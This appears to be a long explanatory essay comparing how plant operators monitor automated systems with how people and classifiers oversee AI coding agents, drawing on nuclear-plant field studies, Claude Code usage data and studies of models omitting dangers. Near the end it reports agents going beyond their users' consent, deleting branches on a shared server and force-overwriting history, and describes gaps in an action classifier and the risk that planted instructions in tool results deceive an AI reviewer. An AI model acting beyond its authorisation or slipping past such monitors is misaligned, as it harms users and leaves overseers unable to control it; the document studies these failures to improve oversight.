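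The developers had adopted four shortcuts for reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They assumed the agent had done what its plan described. They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations, expecting to notice anything wrong. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent, sometimes taking agreement between two agents as further reassurance. One developer had released a feature in a programming language learned within the past month, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

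Of these shortcuts, relying on tests is the most like relying on alarms. A test compares what the code does with a result that somebody specified in advance, so it cannot catch a fault that nobody thought to test for. One developer defended the practice on the condition that people take full responsibility for the tests, arguing that if the tests captured everything the product's designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code at all. That would require a complete specification, which Bainbridge thought designers lacked for the tasks they left to operators. Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that agents wrote some of the tests themselves, in which case the same misunderstanding can get into both the code and the tests.

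One developer instead read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings that depended on someone knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes but were strict with established products. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and people describing their own monitoring may leave out glances they make without noticing.

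### What the usage data add

Data from Claude Code cover many more people in much less depth. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

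Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the rise in interruptions is a sign of some form of active monitoring. That would fit the Canadian findings well, since the people who know the process best would be choosing when to look.

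The shift has other possible explanations, and Anthropic mentions some of them. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone watches. The default settings also pushed new users towards approving each action, so part of the shift may reflect the product's design. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself categorised, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice from the clock without following the work.

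Even experienced users left about 91 per cent of turns uninterrupted, and the data do not show whether they were watching during those turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been watching as closely as before and finding less to correct, since the number of interventions depends on how often the agent needs correcting as well as on how attentive its user is.

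Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, bears on the knowledge that active monitoring requires. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15 per cent of sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passed tests. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figure was between 28 and 33 per cent.

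Knowledge of the subject mattered more than a background in programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who catches the unusual case that it handles wrongly at the end of the month. An accountant like this knows which parts of the work to check. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the AI model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify and whether they corrected it. The model also counted passed tests as evidence of success, which is one of the shortcuts the developers used.

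### Whether a classifier can finish the design

Developers, like operators, can change what they watch. An action classifier, by contrast, applies the same rules to every action unless somebody changes them. It won't, on its own, request a diagram or start checking one folder more closely than the others.

People can do some of that reshaping for it. A user who writes "don't push" tightens Claude Code's classifier for the session, much as an operator moves an alarm limit for the length of a job. Putting the check in software also has the advantage that Anthropic can revise the default rules for every user at once, whereas an open recorder door helps only the people in that control room. But someone first has to realise that the rules need changing. Since auto mode notifies users only of blocked actions, they will notice rules that are too strict much more readily than rules that are too loose.

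Developers who change what they see also rely on the agent to produce the new view, whereas an operator who opens the recorder door still sees a pen moved by a sensor. An AI agent draws the data-flow diagram and may misread the code, just as an agent may have made mistakes when writing it. One developer in the interviews estimated that an agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about a tenth of the time, and said they were always confident.

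Product designers could do more of the work in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and runs code. They first gave twelve people the existing display, a long record of steps with summaries in between. On a question about the price of aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In another task, a participant's pizza order ended up with extra items. The participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three additions to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

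The researchers then tested three kinds of summary with another twelve people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably, much like the developers who habitually judged the work by the plan.

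For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 of a standard deviation, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The size of these effects is uncertain with so few people, but the result is a reason not to judge such a display by how quickly or comfortably people use it.

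### Displays that show how the plant works

A simulator experiment in the nuclear industry had more success. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) compared three sets of displays. Burns, from the Canadian field studies, was one of the researchers. The traditional displays were computer versions of a plant's original wall panels, with diagrams of pipes, pumps and valves. The advanced displays added some graphics and small trend charts to those diagrams. For the ecological displays, the designers analysed how the plant works and drew the underlying relationships, such as the balance of mass and energy, so that operators could see them directly.

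The ecological displays are meant to help operators handle events that designers fail to foresee. Conventional displays are designed around what operators need to know for each expected event, and operators may need different information in an unexpected one. But mass and energy must balance in every event, so a display of the balance can reveal that something is wrong even if nobody has imagined the fault. Designers of displays for AI agents have no equally general law. The nearest substitute may be a statement of the task's requirements, but users often change their minds about those as the work goes on.

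Six licensed crews from a matching plant each worked through six scenarios. The plant's procedures covered the faults in three scenarios but not in the other three. The researchers scored the turbine operators because the ecological displays covered only the steam side of the plant. They scored the period before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed, so that they could measure monitoring when there was no alarm to respond to. An expert in the room awarded points for actions that specialists had listed beforehand as good performance, and the analysis adjusted the scores for workload.

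The ecological displays gave a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only when the procedures did not cover the fault. When the procedures covered the fault, the type of display made little difference at any stage. It also made little difference after the alarm in the unanticipated scenarios, where the theory behind the ecological displays had predicted that they would help operators work out what to do. This pattern accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in scores. Six crews is a small sample, and the faults were unanticipated only for the crews and their procedures, since the experimenters had written the faults.

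## Noticing problems that no alarm covers

Even a display built around mass and energy can show only what instruments measure. People in a plant also notice signs that no instrument measures and no procedure mentions, such as a new rattle in a pump or a puddle under a pipe. Tacit noticing means sensing that something is wrong before being able to say what it is, or without any rule that covers it. Unlike active monitoring, which is a deliberate search, it often happens while people are busy with something else.

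Unlike an alarm, tacit noticing needs no limit fixed in advance. Statistical anomaly detection needs none either, because the software learns the usual pattern of readings and flags departures from it. But somebody still has to choose which readings it monitors, and an unusual reading is not necessarily a bad one. The software might flag a harmless test that the plant runs once a year and miss a slow leak that was already there when it learned the pattern.

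A guess is harder to tell apart from tacit noticing, since a person who has noticed something tacitly may also be unable to give a reason. Tacit noticing responds to something real in the surroundings, so over many occasions it should be right more often than chance, but a single correct hunch could be either one.

### Knowledge that people have not put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, they can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how. They rely on the features while attending to the whole face. An operator who hears that a pump is labouring may similarly rely on its pitch and rhythm without being able to describe either.

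The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by why it goes unstated. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so, perhaps because nobody asked or because those who have it don't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on having a body. A cyclist balances without using the equations that describe balancing, and couldn't apply them fast enough anyway. Collective tacit knowledge comes from belonging to a group. Cycling in traffic, for example, takes a sense of what other road users will tolerate, which varies with the city and the situation.

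These reasons affect how hard it is to have a machine do the noticing. Relational knowledge only needs to be written down. Collins thought somatic knowledge posed no deep problem for machines, since one with suitable sensors can do the calculations that a cyclist cannot. He thought collective knowledge was the hard case, because people learn it by taking part in a group and it keeps changing. That claim is less secure now that language models have learned from an enormous amount of what groups of people write to one another, but most of a crew's shared understanding of its own boiler is not in writing.

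### Judging a machine by sound and touch

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes American pulp and paper mills that were moving workers from the shop floor into computerised control rooms. Some workers used to judge the moisture in a roll of pulp by slapping it. One used to judge how well a boiler was running by its sound and the colour of its fire, and became afraid of it when only numbers were available.

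The German sociologist Fritz Böhle studied similar skills in metalworking. His *Relevance of Experience-based Work in Modern Processes* (1994) quotes workers who recognised faults from the sound of a machine and used a gauge only to confirm what they had already felt with their hands. Some had premonitions that "something isn't quite right" without knowing what was wrong. According to Böhle, they remember past situations whole, with their movements, smells and noises, and notice how the present one differs.

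Böhle calls this way of working "subjectifying action". In "objectifying action", by contrast, a person keeps a distance from the machine, collects exact data and treats feelings as a source of error. He argues that workers need both, because they also have to think in the logic of the technical system and neither way of working can replace the other.

The quotations all come from metalworkers, who stand next to their machines. For process plants, Böhle refers to other research, including Böhle and Rose's *Technik und Erfahrung* (1992), a book on work in highly automated systems. *Computerized manufacturing and sensory perception* (Böhle, Milkau and Rose, 1992) mentions reports that people who monitor highly automated facilities have, or need, a "sixth sense" for what the instruments are about to show or do not show at all. It presents this as something for researchers to explain, and its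 own detailed findings also concern machine tools.

Interviews of this kind show that workers trust their senses, but not that their senses are right. Böhle and colleagues found that intuitive judgements gave workers certainty, but people can be certain and wrong, and they tend to remember the premonitions that came true. Workers who say that engineers have "no feeling for it" also have an interest in saying so. The workers' actions are somewhat better evidence than their statements. When manufacturers enclosed the new computer-controlled machines, some workers broke safety rules by removing the covers to see the machining better.

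A machinist also gets good practice, because a bad cut shows up within minutes and corrects a false impression. But serious faults in a power station are rare, and an operator who feels uneasy about a pump may never learn whether the unease was justified. This kind of skill probably carries over best to faults that plant staff often hear and see.

### A leaking tank and a scaffold

Carvalho and colleagues recorded a crew starting up the Brazilian reactor. At about 33 per cent power, a field operator walking around the plant saw an auxiliary tank leaking and telephoned the control room. The tank's level had no alarm window and appeared in the control room only on a chart recorder, on an auxiliary panel far from the main desk. If the level fell too low, the reactor could shut down automatically. The secondary circuit operator told the supervisor that the water was going down and nobody knew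 from where. The supervisor asked whether they could fill the tank while they looked for the leak, and the operator asked a colleague to go and read the level.

Recognising a leak takes little tacit knowledge. Somebody had to be there to see this one, but did not need to know beforehand which tanks lacked an alarm. Engineers could have added an alarm for this tank afterwards, but a walk also covers places where nobody has thought to put one, though only while somebody is passing. This plant did not allow radios or pagers, in case they interfered with the instruments, so a field operator who found something had to get to a telephone. An alarm would have been quicker and more dependable for the one fault it covered.

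Passing by also mattered inside the control room. During the same start-up, the reactor operator saw that a value in the system that keeps the reactor within its limits had stuck at 12.5 when it should have moved to 17.5. It then jumped to 28 and began to oscillate. The operator said that only someone passing the display could have seen it stick. An instrument technician on the telephone could not see the display but recognised the pattern from having met it before. When feedwater flow is low, small variations in it can produce false signals.

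In the boiler case, a panel operator passed over an available boiler because of a scaffold that turned out not to matter. The plant needs steam from an auxiliary boiler after the reactor shuts down, and the previous shift had been working on boiler 1. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the spoken handover left it unclear whether boiler 1 was ready, although a closed work permit correctly indicated that it was available. But the panel operator had heard from field operators that there was a scaffold beside it, and chose to start boiler 2, the spare, which the previous shift had not tested. Boiler 2 failed to start. The supervisor sent the panel operator to look at boiler 1, and learned half an hour later that the scaffold was there to hold up some tubes and was no reason to leave the boiler off.

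A scaffold beside a machine usually means that somebody is still working on it. The panel operator knew this without a rule, and in Collins's terms the knowledge is at least partly collective, because it comes from being around people who put up scaffolds. In this case the inference was wrong and the permit was correct, but the scaffold was still a good reason to check. The plant didn't need the steam for about an hour, so there was time for a half-hour visit, and the mistake was to switch to an untested boiler without making one.

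Neither case shows how often such suspicions are right, because the disruptions that Carvalho and colleagues selected would not include a suspicion that came to nothing and took up nobody's time.

### Experts who look straight at the unexpected

Experienced people can also miss something large and plainly visible. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice a visible but unexpected object while concentrating on a task. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last scan included an inserted picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83 per cent) did not see it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

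Radiologists can miss findings that matter, as well as irrelevant images such as a gorilla. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for nodules. On the last scan, 33 of them failed to report a large breast mass and 15 failed to report swollen lymph nodes. Yet radiologists train to detect findings outside the question they have been asked and are typically expected to report them, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*.

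Experience does not reliably help people notice the unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58 per cent of trainees. But when a patient's head moved in a video of an operation, 42 per cent of anaesthetists noticed, compared with 83 per cent of medical students. Robson and Tangen's *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) states that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Experience plausibly helps people notice surprises that are relevant to their job, but can make them more likely to miss others.

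A plant could not easily solve this problem through hiring. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 samples in which standard measures of cognitive ability hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object. They suggest adding a review by people with different expectations or a different task. The field operator who found the leak was in a similar position, because everyone at the main desk was busy raising the reactor's power.

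### What models leave out when the task is narrow

Instructions can narrow an AI model's answers in a comparable way. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each combined a lung nodule with a life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. The models received each description under three instructions. The open one asked for all clinically significant findings, the focused one asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one told the model to report only the nodule. Two AI models judged whether each answer included the dangerous finding.

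Shin defines the "inattentional gap" for a model and a description as

gap = R(open) − R(task)

where R is 1 if the answer reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not. The average covers only descriptions for which R(open) is 1. A model that cannot recognise a finding at all therefore does not count as having omitted it, and the gap is the share of findings that the model can report but leaves out when the task narrows.

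With the open instruction, all four models in the main experiment reported the dangerous finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. With the strict instruction, no model reported it. The strict result mostly shows that models follow instructions. The focused result is more troubling, because that instruction asked for a detailed work-up but did not forbid mentioning a collapsed lung.

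The focused figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin later reran the test with complete answers, the two OpenAI models still reported the finding in only 19 to 20 per cent of cases. They usually did the requested work well, but in about seven cases out of ten they completed the nodule work-up and left out the danger. Someone who checked only whether the task was done would have passed those answers.

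The effect was weaker for dangers that are harder to ignore. In 36 driving scenarios, the four models had to report on the vehicle ahead while a hazard was present, such as a child entering the road. Under the focused instruction, they mentioned the hazard in 58 to 97 per cent of cases.

Models also seem less likely to report a danger when they are asked for a narrow answer. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, reports of the danger fell from 100 per cent to almost none, and the average answer shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. As Shin added questions, the answers grew longer and Claude Haiku's reports recovered to 88 per cent, though the OpenAI models stayed at zero. Shin did not test action classifiers, but the finding is a reason for caution about them. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier gives a one-word verdict, which leaves no room to mention anything else.

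Three larger models took a version of the test with 24 scenarios. GPT-5 never reported the danger under the focused or strict instruction, but only 9 focused and 21 strict comparisons were usable because its reasoning often used up the space for an answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 83 to 96 per cent. Shin then told Opus that mentioning any other finding, or any safety caveat, would count as failing the task, and it still reported the danger in 96 per cent of cases. A model given a narrow task can therefore still report a danger outside it. Shin suggests that the models differ because companies weigh obedience and safety reporting differently in training, but only the companies can check this.

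Several of these models are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and all three companies have since released stronger models. No one seems to have published a repeat of Shin's test with current models, so the percentages are not a guide to how today's monitors behave. Shin names two related tests, but neither settles the matter. *MixRea* (2026) examines whether models miss subtle cues in multiple-choice questions, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) examines whether they point out defects in the request itself, such as a reference to an object that is not in the picture.

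For a closer parallel with the gorilla, Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and had the four models from the main experiment count the ribs. GPT-4o's rib-counting answers never mentioned the star, though 96 per cent of its answers did when the prompt was to describe everything. Across the four models, between 46 and 100 per cent of the rib-counting answers left the star out, a range that includes the 83 per cent of radiologists who missed the gorilla. The comparison is loose, because Drew and colleagues asked the radiologists afterwards, in increasingly specific questions, whether they had noticed anything, while Shin scored the models only on what they volunteered. A model that left out the star might well have mentioned it if asked.

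### A second reviewer with an open question

Shin also tried a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote nodule reports for the 24 scenarios and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and it restored all 24 findings.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the four models had already reported nearly every danger when asked an open question, and the second review was in effect another open question. The scenario writer had also described each danger in words, so the reviewer only had to recognise its importance, not detect it in an image or a sound. Still, the result supports Hults and colleagues' suggestion about reviewers with a different task, and a second reading by a model costs much less than one by a second radiologist.

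The reviewer also raises false alerts. When Shin gave it 24 descriptions with no dangerous finding besides the nodule, it raised an alert on three of them. These alerts concerned the nodule's classification or missing remarks, and none invented an emergency. If one report in a hundred omitted something dangerous, then at Shin's rates 1,000 reports would produce 10 useful alerts and about 124 false ones, and the people who receive them might soon treat them as nuisance alarms. This estimate is rough because it depends on three alerts and an assumed frequency, but any reviewer that looks for rare problems can raise more false alerts than useful ones, even if its false-alert rate is low.

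### Results that look complete

In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, nothing looked odd in the result from the agent that used one fly in place of the whole group. Another task was to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). Tracking software records the position of the leg tips in each video frame. The agent calculates speeds from these positions, smooths the speeds, and compares them with a cutoff. It must also label only the periods when a separate file shows that the fly is walking, because a grooming fly moves its legs too.

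The lead researcher had a quick visual check for this analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a plot should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, an earlier step has gone wrong. The researcher also described an error that this check would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one frame. The code would still run, and the plot would look plausible because the legs would still alternate. Passi and Singh do not say how often this happened.

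Much of the knowledge in these examples is relational. Biologists can say that an average should be taken fly by fly, and programmers know the difference between the two ways of counting. Once told these points, an AI reviewer can check every run against them, probably more patiently than a person would. A general reviewer might find the indexing error without being told, because programmers often write about it. But it would have less reason to object to the single fly unless it knew why this laboratory cares about differences between individual flies.

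### What an AI reviewer could notice

If its instructions allow it, an AI reviewer can read every step of an agent's work with an open question in mind, including the routine steps that a person would skim. In a plant, a model could watch the tank level on the neglected chart recorder all day if somebody had connected the recorder to it. It might also have done better than the panel operator with the boiler, because it would have relied on the closed permit.

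The same reviewer would not have known about the scaffold, which the panel operator had heard about in conversation. On another night a scaffold might mean that a worker is still inside the boiler's enclosure and the permit is wrong. Cameras, microphones and vibration sensors could give a model some of what a person picks up on a walk, and Collins's view of somatic knowledge gives no reason to think machines cannot learn to use that information. But somebody has to decide where to put the sensors, and the designers had not thought an alarm worth having on the tank that leaked.

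The need to be present is a smaller obstacle when an agent works only with software, because most of what happens leaves a record that another model could read. Noticing a problem then depends mainly on whether the reviewer has access to that record. Claude Code's classifier, however capable, cannot notice anything odd in the tool results that Anthropic withholds from it. But a reviewer that read those results would be easier to deceive with instructions planted in them.

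Knowledge of local history is harder to hand over to a model. The instrument technician recognised a signal as false because of earlier experience with low flow, and a developer may remember that a folder marked as obsolete still feeds the monthly accounts. A model can use such facts once they are in its instructions or in a record it can search. Until then, someone who knows them has to watch the work or at least be reachable by phone.

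## Deciding what to do when the procedure does not fit

Someone who notices a problem still has to decide what to do, and the written procedure may not help. Carvalho and colleagues recorded three kinds of exception in the Brazilian plant. Sometimes no rule applied. Sometimes two rules conflicted, and neither document specified which took priority. In other cases, a rule clearly applied, but following it would have worked against its purpose.

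The last kind came up in the training simulator. An emergency procedure required the crew to reduce the pressure in the primary circuit to 80 bar, and they did. The instructor stopped the session and said they should have checked a graph of pressure against temperature first, even though the instruction was unconditional. Water boils if the pressure is too low for its temperature, and boiling coolant cools the reactor core poorly. The operators understood this at once. They replied, in coarser words, that they would be in trouble if they did not follow the procedures.

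To handle an exception well, a person needs to understand both the problem and the reason for the rule. Without knowing the reason, they cannot judge what harm departing from the rule would do. They also need the authority to depart from it and enough time to find out what is happening. Since their judgement may be wrong, it helps to choose a course that can be undone and to watch for signs that it should be.

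### Tests that required a cold reactor

One night the crew shut down the reactor at 23:30. The work schedule called for instrumentation tests immediately afterwards, but the test procedure required a "sub-critical cold" reactor, in which the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant has cooled to about 50°C and lost its pressure. Reaching that state takes at least six hours. The crew could not follow both documents, and an instrument technician was in the control room asking whether to begin.

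The supervisor asked what conditions the tests required and was told that the reactor had to be cold. The supervisor then told the technician to check how the tests would affect the primary circuit and which conditions were "really necessary". Five minutes later the technician came back with part of an answer. The tests would change signals in only one channel of the limitation system, which keeps the reactor within its limits. The technician began to explain how many channels the system needed to work, but the foreman interrupted to say that it didn't matter, since the reactor was already shut down. The technician still had doubts. The supervisor, who had much else to do, approved the tests and told the technician to get out of the control room.

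Nobody had found out why the reactor had to be cold. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that tests on a hot reactor might give invalid results or interfere with the removal of heat from the core. The foreman's remark dealt with neither possibility. A reactor that has shut down no longer needs protection against a power surge, but its fuel still gives off heat, which the crew was still removing.

Interference was the reason that mattered that night. Alarms went off as soon as the tests began. The automatic control system used the same signals as the alarms, so it also began blocking important equipment, including the system that removes heat from the reactor. The reactor operator complained that the crew could not tell whether the stoppages came from the tests or from a real fault. At 2 a.m., about two hours after approving the tests, the supervisor stopped them under pressure from the other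 operators. The supervisor tried again at 4 a.m., with heat removal running, but the same problems came back and the tests were stopped for good at 5:15. The reactor became cold at about seven.

The supervisor was right to ask what the requirement was for, which is more than either document encouraged anyone to do. The decision was also reversible, because the tests could be stopped at any moment. But the supervisor approved them without getting an answer. Waiting would have taken several hours out of a tight schedule, while testing carried a risk that nobody had worked out. When the reason for a safety requirement is unknown and obeying it only delays the work, it is usually better to obey it.

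Two hours was also a long time to leave the crew with signals they could not trust. The second attempt is the hardest to defend, because by then everyone had seen what the tests did and the reactor still wasn't cold. In an interview afterwards, the supervisor said, "I should not have authorized those tests", and explained that the shutdown period was very short. The objection does not depend on hindsight, since the answer was already missing at midnight.

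Carvalho and colleagues partly blame the procedure, which stated the requirement without the reason. Another crew ran into the same difficulty while testing the primary circuit for leaks before a startup. The test procedure required them to disconnect a pump electrically, although the pump was off and its outlet valve was closed and locked. Disconnecting it would have meant repeating an eight-hour pump test completed the day before. The foreman asked what the procedure writer's "primary concern" was. After discussing it for about twenty minutes and looking at the engineering diagrams, the crew decided to ignore the requirement, relying on their shared understanding of the plant's condition. Carvalho and colleagues do not report that anyone found out why the writer wanted the pump disconnected.

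### Raising the power to steady a reading

No rule covered the oscillating reading that the reactor operator noticed during startup. The operator took the cautious course and stopped raising the power. But the instrument technician on the telephone thought that low feedwater flow was causing false signals, and the flow would increase only if the power did. If the technician was right, the crew would have to raise the power to stop the oscillation.

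The technician suggested raising the power by 5 per cent to see whether the reading settled. According to Carvalho and colleagues, no procedure covered raising the power of a large reactor for this purpose. The operator put the idea to the supervisor, who agreed, and it worked.

This was a better decision than the one about the tests, and not only because it turned out well. The crew had a specific explanation that predicted what would happen next. If the reading had kept oscillating at the higher flow, they would have had good reason to doubt the explanation and could have reduced the power again. The step was small, and the operator was watching the reading it was meant to change.

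The decision was still risky, because the technician could not see the display and the reading belonged to the system that keeps the reactor within its limits. If the fault had been real, the crew would have been raising the power while part of that protection was unreliable. One success cannot show how often such a diagnosis would be right.

### Emergencies that outran the procedures

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) studied more crews facing the same exceptions in a simulator study for the NRC, *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. They wanted to know whether operators with detailed emergency procedures need to do more than follow the steps. They ran two kinds of emergency at two plants, with up to 11 crews at each, and analysed 38 cases from video recordings. In one emergency, reactor coolant leaked into a neighbouring system.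 In the other, the steam generators lost their feedwater and could no longer carry heat away from the reactor, while a relief valve on the primary circuit leaked.

The researchers found six kinds of situation in which the crews had to think beyond the procedures:

- A step told them to find and isolate a leak but left them to work out how.
- The relevant guidance was in a procedure that they could not always reach by following the written transitions from one procedure to the next.
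- They had to tell the effects of their own actions from the effects of a fault.
- A step was wrong for the situation.
- The sequence of procedures was taking them in an unhelpful direction.
- They had to decide whether to start a safety system when doing so would help one safety goal and might harm another.

The clearest example of a wrong step came after crews at one plant had restored the feedwater by an alternative route. Under the rules, they then had to return to an earlier procedure, which included a step to close the valves they had just opened. Closing them would have cut off the feedwater again. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open, mostly without discussion. The procedure writers had foreseen this kind of problem, and the accompanying guide stated that "some judgment is required" to avoid undoing a recovery. The crews therefore had an obvious reason to skip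 the step and a kind of permission to do so.

The next decision was harder. Another step required the crews to start safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the primary circuit, if the pressure had fallen below 1,830 pounds per square inch. It had, but they had been cooling the plant rapidly, and water shrinks as it cools, so the pressure would have fallen even without a leak. Starting the injection unnecessarily could have made them lose the feedwater a second time. All seven crews that reached this step decided against it. Five were right, but the other two still had a leaking valve.

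Those two crews were right that the cooling was lowering the pressure, but it caused only part of the fall. The foreman in Brazil had made a similar mistake by relying on the reactor having shut down, which was true but insufficient. One of the two crews started safety injection later, when the coolant came too close to boiling. The other had not recognised the leak by the time the simulation ended. Unusually, most of that crew's members knew the scenario in advance and were feeding information to the one operator who did not, so its run tested one person's judgement more than a crew's.

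Roth and colleagues also recorded how crews checked themselves before departing from a step. One crew looked for other signs of a leak, such as radiation or rising pressure in the building around the reactor, and found none. In another crew, an adviser argued that injection would do no good. The operator in charge of the procedures agreed but worried about "the letter of the law", and told a colleague to watch the water level so they could start injection if it did not hold. The level recovered. Unlike the Brazilian supervisor, this operator had set a definite condition for changing the decision.

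Crews did not always use the discretion a procedure gave them. At the other plant, a written caution allowed crews to start safety injection if conditions "degraded". Most did not realise this, and the majority let conditions get worse until they reached a limit with more explicit instructions. Crews at the first plant read the same word more broadly, and some thought a fairly low water level was reason enough to consider injection.

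Time was another constraint, because stopping to investigate a leak delays cooling the plant. In the leak scenarios, crews that split up, with some members investigating while others continued the procedure, took an average of 33 minutes to reach the cooldown procedure, compared with 52 minutes for crews that alternated between the two jobs. The crews chose how to work, so the faster ones may have been better crews.

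The study is good evidence that crews need judgement as well as procedures in a complicated emergency, and that trained crews usually exercise it. In each scenario, at least one crew had trouble finding the source of the problem. But the researchers designed the scenarios to be demanding, so the results do not show how often procedures are inadequate in real emergencies.

### Controllers with few options left

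How much operators can improvise depends on what other options they still have. Emery Roe and Paul Schulman studied this in the control room of the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid. They began during the electricity crisis of 2001 and published the results in *High Reliability Management* (2008). Controllers there have to keep supply and demand balanced from moment to moment, regardless of the plans made the day before.

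Roe and Schulman describe four ways of working, which depend on how unpredictably the grid is changing and how many options the controllers have. When the grid is calm and options are plentiful, controllers work "just in case", with reserves they may never need. When it is volatile but they still have options, they work "just in time" and improvise a response from whatever is available. When it is volatile and they have few options, they have to work "just for now", with quick fixes that can make the next problem worse. The fourth way, "just this way", is to impose a single course of action on everyone, for example by declaring an emergency and ordering cuts in demand.

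This adds to the cases from nuclear plants because it means the best answer to an exception is sometimes a stricter rule. Controllers who have run out of good improvisations can make the situation more predictable by giving up some freedom. At 4 a.m., the Brazilian supervisor could have ruled out all testing until the reactor was cold. Instead, the second attempt caused more disturbance while the crew depended on the heat-removal system.

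In slides for a NASA workshop on the move to autonomous systems, Schulman describes such controllers as professionals who combine formal knowledge with experience and take responsibility for the system beyond their own tasks. This is a plausible account of what makes improvisation safer, but it comes largely from watching one organisation, and nobody can test how the crisis would have gone if the controllers had kept strictly to their instructions.

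### Consent that does not cover the action

An AI agent's rules come partly from the user's instructions, which leave a lot out. A user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository may mean only the copies on their own computer. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent given roughly that instruction deleted branches on the shared server, which the instruction neither forbade nor clearly allowed.

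In Claude Code's auto mode, an action classifier replaces most approval prompts. When the procedure does not fit, the mode by default treats whatever the agent chooses on its own initiative as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, drawn from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The classifier let through 17 per cent of them, or about nine.

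In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR", the classifier took this to cover a forced overwrite of the code's shared history, which the user had not mentioned. In other cases, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic describes the classifier as finding "approval-shaped evidence" without checking whether the approval covered everything the action would affect. The foreman and the two simulator crews made a similar mistake when they relied on a fact that was true and relevant but not sufficient.

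More reasoning did not solve the problem. The classifier's quick first stage, which errs on the side of blocking, missed only 6.6 per cent of these actions. Well over half of the final misses were therefore actions that the first stage had flagged and the second stage allowed after reasoning about them. The second stage is meant to reduce unnecessary blocks, which it does very well, but doing so also causes some misses. Anthropic tried changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

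With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which may make the result look better than it should, and the collection can include only actions that somebody noticed. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, though, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The cause of the misses is more informative than the exact rate. A classifier can reliably recognise a forced overwrite and still misjudge what a particular user meant to allow.

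### The PocketOS deletion

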